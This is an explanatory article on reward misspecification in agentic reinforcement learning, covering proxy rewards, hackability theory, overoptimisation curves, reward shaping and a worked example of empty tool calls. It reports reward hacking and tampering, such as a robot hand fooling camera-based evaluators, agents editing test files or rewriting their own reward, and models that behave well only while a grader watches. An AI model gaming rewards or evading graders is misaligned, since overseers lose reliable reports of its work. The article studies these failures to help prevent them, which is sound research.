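# Reward misspecification in agentic training: how rewarding the signs of work produces the appearance of work

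## How agents are trained and what their rewards measure

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a training reward measures and what its designers want done. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Developers now use this method to train agents, meaning language models that act in steps, calling tools such as a browser or a code interpreter and reading the results. For most jobs, nobody can directly measure whether the agent did the work well, so developers reward signs of work instead, such as a passed test, a logged search or a favourable review. Heavy training on these signs can teach an agent to produce them without doing the work.

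The problem is older than language-model agents. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post about joint research with DeepMind, described a robot hand trained to grasp objects. Human evaluators compared pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to the goal, and their choices supplied the reward. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators had a single camera angle (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026), and from that angle a grip and a near miss looked alike. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let evaluators judge depth.

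### The training loop

A task is what the people who set the work want done, whether or not anything measures it. Suppose the task is to cancel a customer's order in a shop's database. The agent reads the written request, reasons about it, calls a tool to look up the order, and reads the result. It continues reasoning and calling tools until it gives a final answer or runs out of turns. One complete attempt, including all its steps and tool calls, is a rollout. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives the standard notation, in which a rollout *y* is a sequence of actions and observations, and a reward *R(y)* arrives at the end. The training objective is to find the model with the highest average *R(y)* over the training questions, so the task enters the objective only through *R*.

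Agent World Model, the system described in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), generates simulated online services, each with its own database and tools. At every training step, the agent attempts 64 tasks 16 times each, which makes 1,024 rollouts in separate copies of the services. The system scores the rollouts and adjusts the model, then repeats the process for up to 96 steps.

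The adjustment compares each rollout's reward with those of the other attempts at the same task. The rollout's advantage is *A = (R − m)/s*, where *R* is its reward and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of the 16 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the actions in the successful rollouts more probable and the actions in the others less probable. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

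Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, point out that outcome-based methods assign the same advantage to every decision in a rollout, whatever it contributed. If an agent runs a pointless search and then solves the problem, the search gets as much credit as the solution. Such a search is an empty call, a tool call that contributes nothing to the answer but is still logged as tool use. The credit for empty calls should average out over many rollouts if they are as common in failures as in successes. A chance association between empty calls and outcomes can upset that balance, as can any bonus for searching.

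Dividing by the spread also removes the scale of the reward. Suppose two attempts out of 16 earn 0.1 for partial success and the others earn nothing. Those two have an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if they had earned 1. On any task where no attempt does better, a small reward for partial success therefore reinforces those attempts as strongly as a full reward would.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection favours high-reward behaviour over what the model did before. More training steps increase it, and a penalty for diverging from the starting model reduces it. Agent World Model applies such a penalty with a weight of 0.001.

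### What the usual signals register

Developers can rarely reward the task itself. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore rewarded the game score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels, killing monsters repeatedly. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone, are hard to specify. In both cases, developers use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the task.

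Dharna and colleagues treat the NetHack result as an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that once people turn a measure into a target, it "ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. The saying doesn't specify when a measure fails or how badly, which researchers try to establish through formal results on proxies.

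Proxy rewards for agents are either outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result, or process rewards, which are given for intermediate steps such as calling a tool or keeping to a format. The simplest outcome reward compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. This comparison is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it doesn't measure how the agent reached the answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this encourages models to guess, fabricate reasoning and misuse tools. The comparison also requires a stored answer, which most office work lacks.

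Developers check an agent's code with unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Passing shows how the code behaves on those inputs, but not how it behaves on others or whether another programmer could maintain it. Automatic checks on other kinds of work are often much weaker. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly report that lists a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. The report passes a check that the file exists, and it can also pass a review by a language model that reads it as a whole. The paper proposes recomputing each figure from the source and returning the comparison as a receipt, but it does not evaluate this as a training reward.

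Format checks test whether the output has the required shape, so a correctly formed call can pass even if it goes to the wrong tool. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a universal constraint across tasks. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) score the format +1 or −1 and give that score a small weight so that it stays secondary.

Rewards for the tool calls themselves come closer to measuring the work, and their details matter. Many systems add up separate credits for the right tool name, the right argument names and the right argument values. Liu and colleagues weight these 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With plain addition, a call to the wrong tool whose arguments happened to match would score 0.6 out of 1, so their version gives no credit for the arguments unless the tool is right. When they replaced it with an additive reward from earlier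 work, accuracy on API-Bank, a test of tool use, fell from 72.2% to 65.3%. An all-or-nothing reward did about as badly (64.8%), so denying credit to calls to the wrong tool is not enough; the agent also needs partial credit to learn from. Their scheme penalizes missing calls but not superfluous ones. They also leave examples that call for a direct answer out of the reinforcement learning, so an agent trained this way gets no practice in declining to use a tool.

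Other designs reward how much an agent uses tools or how it uses them, and some penalise redundant calls. *Learning to Present* (2026) reports that training a slide-making agent with a bonus of 0.01 per successful step ended in collapse, in which an agent's behaviour narrows during training to one tool, source or routine. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, gave a coordinating agent bonuses for genuine speed-ups from parallel work and for sub-agents that finished their jobs. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), they gradually reduced both bonuses to zero during training so that the agent could not keep earning them by creating unnecessary sub-agents. The company's account has too little detail for others to reproduce the result.

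*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains an agent to write weather reports. A report can earn a quality score only after a minimum amount of successful tool use; otherwise, the rollout receives a fixed penalty. This rule is meant to stop the agent from inventing a plausible forecast without looking at the data. It ensures that the agent retrieved something, but not that the forecast is based on what it retrieved. The training addresses that only indirectly, by comparing the report's claims with those in a reference report.

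The quality score in that system comes from a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output to supply the reward or the test result. Judge models usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria, which makes it possible to score work with no single right answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports. Its judge receives the question, the report and one criterion at a time, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4. The judge's instructions forbid credit for merely mentioning related topics. But the judge doesn't receive the record of the agent's searches, so for this part of the reward, a well-supported sentence can score the same as a correct guess. According to Wang and colleagues, the reward also inherits the judge's blind spots and preferences in language.

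Human approval works for the widest range of tasks, because a person can recognise a good result without being able to define it. But it is slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train a second model to predict it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind the robot-hand post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. They fitted a reward to these choices, which predicts that people will prefer a clip about 73% of the time if its total reward is one point higher than the other's. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the fitted reward sometimes captured only half of the video game Pong, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons as the agent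 changes helps with this problem, but not with the robot hand, where the picture lacked the necessary information.

Current systems mix these signals. *AgentOmnia* (2026), for instance, scores each rollout with rule-based checks, a rubric or both, depending on the kind of task.

### One published reward

Agent World Model combines a reward for completing the task with rules about how the agent calls tools. A rollout receives 1.0 if the agent completes the task, 0.1 if it completes part of it and 0 otherwise, and every step in the rollout receives the same reward. A malformed call ends the rollout immediately with a reward of −1. Malformed calls include those with a missing reasoning section, an invented tool name or arguments that do not fit the tool's specification. The agent must also begin by listing the available tools, exactly once, and in a rollout with several turns it must then make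 at least one more successful call.

Wang and colleagues found that with the format penalty, malformed calls soon became rare and rollouts took about 27% less time. Without it, the error rate was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%.

The format reward may also make models less resistant to hallucination. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool calling, the mid-sized model (8 billion parameters) improved overall from 53.8 to 65.9, but its score for resisting hallucination fell from 76.4 to 70.8. The researchers think the format reward is the likely cause, because it always encourages tool use and penalises refusals. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the smaller and larger models' scores on the same measure hardly changed (73.9 to 73.7, and 77.9 to 78.4).

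To decide whether the agent completed a task, the system runs code that compares the database before and after, then gives the findings and the rollout to a judge model. Each check can correct mistakes the other would make. In one case, an error in a tool call led an agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. Those later calls succeeded, so a judge reading only the transcript could have accepted the work, but the database showed that the real event had not changed. In another case, the agent completed the task without changing the database, which code alone would have recorded as a failure. The mid-sized model scored 55.5 on BFCLv3 when trained with the judge alone, 60.0 with code alone, and 65.9 with both.

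The judge remains a source of noise. Wang and colleagues had three models judge 100 rollouts five times each. GPT-5.1 gave at least one dissenting verdict on 9.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18.0% and the open model Qwen3.5 on 23.7%. Wang and colleagues take the high agreement between judges as a sign that the verdicts capture genuine completion. I would be more cautious if the reward mattered, because they measured only consistency, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

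### Misspecification, hacking, tampering and inability

Wang and colleagues' survey defines a training reward as misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective, which nobody observes. A judge that scores the polished report with an incorrect figure of 92% above a plain one with the correct 78% reverses the order, while a check that the file exists scores the two as equal. By this definition, almost every practical reward is misspecified for some outputs. This need not do harm, as long as training never leads the agent to outputs where the rankings differ.

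Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward without accomplishing the task. It does not require intent. The NetHack agents, for example, had no information that anyone wanted them to leave the early levels.

Misspecification is a fault in the reward, but an agent can also tamper with a well-specified reward. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts customer records. If the tests contain only three lists, an agent can pass by writing code that returns those three answers without sorting anything, so the reward is misspecified. If the tests are thorough, an agent with access to the test file might edit it so that every check passes. This is reward tampering, which locking the file would prevent but better tests would not. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar line between flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, but concede that it is fuzzy because the two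 together define what the agent faces. The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats gaming and tampering as related but distinct, and notes that models rewrote their own reward in under 1% of held-out trials in the 2024 tampering experiment by Denison and colleagues. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining different mechanisms of reward hacking into a single rate.

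An agent may also be unable to sort the records. Inability differs from hacking in that it normally earns a low reward, but it becomes hacking if the agent reports success and is rewarded for the report. An agent can also fail because the task is impossible. In Agent World Model's training, the mid-sized model never solved 23.7% of its tasks. Some were presumably too hard for it, but others may have been impossible because of bugs in the simulated services. In a sample of those services, one judge model estimated that bugs blocked 11.5% of tasks, and another estimated 14%.

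A reward signal that tracks work can stop tracking it, and a rising reward doesn't show whether this has happened, because the reward rises in either case. A counterfactual test can sometimes help, by changing or removing one thing, such as a tool's result, and checking whether the agent's answer depends on it. The evidence so far on when this happens and how to detect it comes from mathematical theory, experiments that train agents on faulty rewards, accidents in real training runs, tests that offer trained models a shortcut, expert reviews of work that passed automatic checks, records of deployed systems, and habits that agents pick up in training.

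## What theory says about optimising a proxy

Training on a proxy would carry no risk if raising the proxy's score never made the agent do the task worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a definition. A policy, π, is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and *J₁(π)* and *J₂(π)* are the average totals it earns under two different rewards. The rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with *J₁(π) < J₁(π′)* and *J₂(π) > J₂(π′)*, so that moving from π to π′ raises the first reward and lowers the second. If there is no such pair, they are unhackable on that set. An unhackable proxy may still give the same score to a good policy and a bad one, because the definition allows ties.

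### Proxies that cannot mislead

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone but are worth less.

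This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model chooses its actions probabilistically, which makes safe proxies much rarer. Suppose an agent can write a careful report worth 10, a careless one worth 4, or none, worth 0, and the reward is 1 if the file exists and 0 otherwise. Among these three fixed behaviours, this reward never reverses the true order. But a policy that writes the careful report 60% of the time and otherwise nothing is worth 6 on average and earns an average reward of 0.6, so training favours a policy that always writes the careless report, which is worth only 4 but earns a reward of 1.

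The general proof uses the fact that *J(π)* is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each situation. Each weight is how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later visits discounted. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of discounted visit counts, the direction in which *J(π)* rises fastest. If a set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, training can move a short way in any direction from that policy. Unless the two reward functions have the same direction, some of those moves raise *J(π)* under one and lower it under the other. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, they must therefore rank all the policies identically, or at least one of them must give every policy the same score.

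The theorem holds however the environment works, as long as there are finitely many situations and actions and rewards depend only on the current situation and action. It also holds for the set of policies whose score lies within a fixed margin of the best, so it still applies if training only reaches policies that do well on the proxy.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, apart from an exception that the original proof missed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not lie on a single line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, any proxy that scores them differently either agrees with that ranking or reverses it. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents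 that exploit errors in a model of their environment, but it has no equivalent guarantee for finite lists in that setting. This is relevant to agents that developers train in simulated services.

For an agent rewarded for signs of work, the theorem means that some change in behaviour would improve the signs and worsen the work, but training won't necessarily find that change. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A policy that neglected the dishes and solved climate change would count against a reward for washing dishes, although training is unlikely to find such a policy. They still recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy, which developers should then validate separately.

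### Where the effort goes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much harm an incomplete proxy reward does. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the proxy counts only some of them. The attributes compete for shared resources, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. The machine keeps changing the world in ways that raise the proxy for as long as it can.

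Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with 2 units of each of those and about 6.8 of each of the other two, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 17.6. As the system raises the two measured attributes together, utility climbs to a peak of 20, when all four equal 5. The proxy can still rise, so the system continues until the measured attributes reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. By then utility has dropped to 14.1, below its starting value, although the proxy has risen throughout.

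The proof that omitted attributes end up at their floors is by contradiction. If the process settled with one of them above its floor, the machine could still raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resource on a measured one, so the process would not have settled. A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss, which is roughly that no quantity of the measured attributes can make up for an unlimited loss of an omitted one, and that the omitted one's floor is low enough. Skalse and colleagues describe this as a world where each further gain is worth less and takes more resources.

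An agent has a limited number of turns and tokens. If the reward counts searches but not how carefully the agent reads the results, each turn of reading takes the place of another rewarded search, and the model predicts that training will push reading towards its minimum. This prediction depends on reading and searching competing for the same turns and tokens. If the agent is also rewarded for a correct final answer, and can't get the answer right without reading, it is rewarded for reading indirectly.

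Economists had already met this problem in employee pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, set out to explain why employers may pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. In the simplest case, a worker splits time between a measured job and an unmeasured one, finds an hour of either equally burdensome, and is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat wage. Under a flat wage, the worker has no reason to favour either job and will divide the hours as the employer asks. Any bonus for the measured job, however small, makes an hour of it pay more, so the worker abandons the unmeasured job. An employer who needs both jobs done therefore does best to offer no bonus for the measured one.

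When the jobs compete less for the worker's effort, the best rate of bonus for a worker who is indifferent to risk is *B₁ − kB₂*. Here *B₁* and *B₂* are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured jobs, and *k* is the unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the values are 3 and 5 and each unit displaces half a unit, the best rate is 0.5, below the 3 that the measured work is worth. If each unit displaces 0.6 of a unit, the best rate is zero. A high rate is best when measured effort makes unmeasured effort easier, because *k* is then negative.

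The case for a flat wage assumes a worker who does decent work without a bonus. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is whatever good behaviour it already has when training starts. Weak incentives are also harder to arrange for a model, because dividing rewards by their spread within a group can give a tiny bonus for searching the effect of a large one.

### How the true score rises and falls

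In the recommendation example, utility peaked and then declined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured such curves for language models. To avoid the cost of human ratings, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model's answers against these proxies, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

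They plotted the scores against the new model's distance from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer has one probability under the new model and another under the starting model. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the new model's answers. It is zero if the model has not changed. The formulas use its square root, *d*.

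The researchers compared reinforcement learning with best-of-*n* selection, which leaves the model alone, draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Selection has a known divergence of *log n − (n − 1)/n*, about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-*n*: *R(d) = d(α − βd)*
- reinforcement learning: *R(d) = d(α − β log d)*

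Here *α* sets the early gain and *β* sets how quickly it erodes, and both depend on the proxy's size and the data used to train it. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d = α/(2β)* and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d = e^(α/β − 1)* and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-*n* both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

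In these experiments, penalising divergence from the starting model raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty can still keep a run from diverging past the point where the gold score peaks.

Some methods train the model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence. Smaller models, and models allowed less divergence, relied more on simple features such as an answer's length. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse, so correcting for one simple sign of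 quality is not a general remedy.

Training the proxy on more comparisons helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a law in which the best achievable performance grows in proportion to *√min(log M, K)*, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed divergence from the starting model. Once *K* exceeds *log M*, up to a constant factor, moving further from the starting model brings no gain without more comparisons. Doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

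All of these experiments used learned models to score answers. An agent that discovers it can edit a test file gains a lot of reward at once, and a smooth curve fitted to earlier training would give little warning. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments, in video games and other environments, where the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

### Bonuses for progress

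Reward shaping means adding process rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a bonus for progress towards the goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on each circuit.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus and identified a form that avoids them. Give every state *s* a number *Φ(s)*, its potential, and for a move from *s* to *s′* pay

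*F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*,

where *γ* is the factor by which the learner discounts the next step's reward. Over a whole run the terms cancel in pairs. The potential that one step adds, the next step subtracts, and only the starting state's potential is left. Every policy's total from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. On the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, riding away then costs exactly what riding closer earns, and a full circle pays nothing.

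Ng and colleagues also proved that any change not of this form, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who departs from this form therefore needs to know something about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975. Wiewiora (2011) showed that for several learning algorithms these bonuses produce the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is, so they act as a hint that later experience can correct.

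A fixed bonus for each successful step, like the one under which the slide-making agent collapsed, is not potential-based. To make it so, the developers would have to subtract the accumulated bonus when the rollout ended, because every finished rollout must have the same potential however it went. In training that compares whole rollouts, the bonus would then have no effect. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so their total rewards shift by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the shift. Potential-based bonuses can therefore help only methods that assign credit step by step.

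The guarantee also applies only to the shaping bonus. If the reward for the final result is itself a poor proxy, shaping preserves the policy that is best under that reward, including its faults.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can do serious damage. In its example, an agent can stay in an instrumental state, which is useful only as a route to a goal, or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward *M* but is followed by a very long spell in an ordinary state. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a reward of *M/20* for each step in the instrumental state. If a trip to the goal, including the spell that follows, takes 100 steps, it averages *M/100* per step, so the agent does better on the proxy by staying in the instrumental state forever. The designer has confused the state's value, which lies in what it leads to,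 with a reward for being there. Searching is likewise valuable to a research agent because of what it leads to. A turn limit prevents the agent from searching forever, but the agent could still spend every turn searching.

### Varied training and seeking reward as such

These results hold even for agents that have no notion of reward. A language model has one and can reason about what a grader will look for. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A boat that spins in circles to collect points in a racing game is reward hacking, but it is not reward-seeking. A coding model can be reward-seeking without hacking if it considers writing the expected test results into its program but refrains because a grader would probably notice. Meinke worries that the coding model behaves well under supervision but would stop doing so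 wherever it expected the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research express the pressures that training puts on a trait as measurable quantities. They checked this framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with total computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

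An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explores the reasoning with a toy model. Every rollout either contains reward-seeking reasoning or doesn't, and the share that does changes roughly as in the replicator equation of evolutionary biology,

*dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)*,

where *p* is the share and *r₁* and *r₀* are the average rewards with and without the trait. Both kinds of rollout also improve with practice. A trait that starts out rare has to spread before the ordinary way of doing the task catches up with it.

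Training on more kinds of task can favour reward-seeking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose reward-seeking appears in one rollout in 1,000 and at first earns 0.1 more reward than task-specific habits. If practice on a single kind of task closes this gap steadily over 30 units of training, reward-seeking levels off below half a percent of rollouts. If the same training is spread over ten kinds of task, each gets a tenth of the practice, so task-specific habits need 300 units to catch up. If reward-seeking carries over fully from one kind of task to another, it gains from every unit and passes half of all rollouts after about 80.

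The conclusion holds only if reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at a task does not help a model that reasons about reward. A reader objected that reasoning about the grader has a downside and may depend on ordinary skill at the task, in which case it would be better for training to improve that skill. The extent to which real models have become reward-seekers is disputed. Meinke thinks that they now tend to become reward-seekers, while *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in one open model.

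For proxies, the prediction implies that training on a mix of many tasks and graders may make it more useful for a model to work out what the grader rewards in each new setting. This could happen even though the mix makes any single loophole less useful, which is why a developer might choose it.

### What the theorems leave out about real runs

A training run doesn't consider every policy or continue forever, so theorems about all policies or unlimited optimisation may be of limited use to a developer. The premise of the hackability theorem is itself doubtful for language models. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but there are vastly more texts it might have to respond to, so the policies it can represent are a small part of all policies and don't include every small variation on any of them. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets that lack such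 variations, one with a useful unhackable proxy and one where the proxy fails. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a useful unhackable proxy can exist for real networks.

In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the solution a model ends up with can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first, because early success makes a strategy more frequent, which brings it more reinforcement. A trick that the starting model never attempts gets no reward and can't spread. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves, for an idealised learner, that the balance between a policy's reward and its simplicity determines which policies dominate. It predicts that training moves from simple policies with poor rewards to complex ones with better rewards. The researchers saw this sequence in a small grid world, but it is still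 unclear how closely it describes the training of large models.

If that order holds more widely, the timing of a hack depends on how complicated it is. An agent could learn to repeat a search, which is simple, before it learns to use the results. Deceiving a judge model with a well-constructed false report is complicated, so an agent could start doing it only after a long period in which the proxy seemed reliable. Skalse and colleagues warn about such late hacks because the good early results would encourage developers to trust the proxy and keep training.

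The objection is right that the theorems are not forecasts, but it gives no assurance that a particular run will avoid hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Alexander Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately imperfect proxies and found hacking in five of nine settings. A developer needs to know whether a particular run will lead to hacking, and a condition weaker than unhackability is more useful for this.

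### When a proxy stays safe

Often, training only needs to leave the agent better at the task than it was before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee like this for a reward that it corrects with feedback. The corrected reward is unhackable on a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the corrected reward. This means that an agent that fully optimises the corrected reward can't score higher on it than the reference policy while doing worse at the task. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies that training passes through on the way.

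*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy. Under its definition, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the agent worse at the task than the reference policy. For a language-model agent, the obvious reference policy is the model that training starts from.

The paper then bounds how much of a gain on the proxy is real. Measure the gain on the proxy, *g*, and the true gain, *u*, in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy, and let *r* be their correlation there. Let *x* be the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from the reference. Then

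*u ≥ (g − x√(1 − r²))/r*.

This follows from writing the proxy as *r* times the true reward plus *√(1 − r²)* times an error uncorrelated with it. A shift of size *x* can raise the average error by at most *x*, so the error term adds at most *x√(1 − r²)* to the proxy's gain. The true reward must have contributed at least the rest.

With a correlation of 0.8, an agent that gains one standard deviation on the proxy by moving a distance of 1 must have gained at least half a standard deviation on the true objective. If it moved a distance of 2 for the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.25, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed. The correlation needed to guarantee a true gain therefore rises with the distance the agent moves for a given proxy gain.

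The choice of distance matters too. Chi-squared divergence grows far more than KL divergence when an agent shifts towards behaviour that was rare under the reference policy, and it is infinite for behaviour that the reference policy never showed. Suppose an agent at first searches mainly when it lacks a fact, so the number of searches correlates with the quality of its answers. Rewarding a few more searches keeps it near the behaviour that produced the correlation. Ten repetitions of one query may have almost no precedent in the starting model's rollouts, so the correlation is no evidence that they improve the answer. *Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends a chi-squared penalty on the situations and actions the agent reaches, whereas language-model training usually penalises KL divergence in the choice of words.

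Stopping early relies on the same idea, but it is hard to know when to stop. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so a developer can find the peak only by measuring task performance some other way. A measure too expensive to use on every attempt may be enough, because it only has to detect a downturn. For example, an expert could read a few dozen rollouts at intervals, though this would miss a rare failure.

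A developer can also replace the proxy during the run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who regularly revises the reward, based on the current state of resources, can gain overall even if the machine takes the least helpful route that each reward permits. In the recommendation example, the developer would start rewarding diversity and well-being once they began to fall. Collecting new human comparisons during training, which stopped the Pong-playing agent from settling into endless rallies, is a practical version of this. Somebody still has to examine the attributes that the current reward omits, though revision reduces the work of measuring them.

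## A worked example: paying an agent to use a search tool

This example uses invented numbers to show how a bonus for tool use can raise an agent's reward and its number of searches while its accuracy falls. A developer trains an agent to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for effort, such as the tokens and turns the agent uses. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula, covering many real rewards for visual tools, that adds an outcome reward, a format reward and a tool bonus, then subtracts a penalty for each call. The example has the same form without the format reward.

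The agent can answer in three ways. In a genuine search, it looks for the missing fact and uses what it finds. In an empty call, it submits a trivial query, ignores the result and answers from memory. It can also answer from memory without calling the tool.

| Strategy | Correct | Effort cost | Reward without bonus | Reward with a 0.10 bonus per rollout with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine search | 75% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
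| Empty call | 60% | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| No call | 60% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without a bonus, answering from memory earns the most, because a genuine search adds 0.15 for accuracy but incurs a penalty of 0.20. That would be the right result if the penalty reflected what effort is worth to the developer. Assume instead that the developer chose the penalty to discourage rambling and cares more about accuracy than it implies. The developer sees too few searches and adds 0.10 for any rollout that contains a call, which makes the empty call the best strategy.

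A larger bonus doesn't help, because it raises the reward for genuine and empty calls equally, leaving the empty call 0.03 ahead. A flat bonus works only if a genuine search already earns more than an empty call. If the deduction for searching were 0.16, for example, a genuine search would earn 0.59 without a bonus, just below answering from memory, and the 0.10 bonus would put it first.

### How empty calls take over

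Let *pᵢ* be the share of rollouts that use strategy *i*, and *rᵢ* its average reward. A simple model of training lets each share grow in proportion to *exp(T rᵢ)*:

*pᵢ(T) = pᵢ(0) exp(T rᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(0) exp(T rⱼ)*.

*T* measures optimisation pressure. The formula solves the replicator equation, which the toy model of reward-seeking also used. The shares it gives also maximise average reward minus a KL penalty with weight 1/*T*, so *T* = 200 corresponds to a weight of 0.005.

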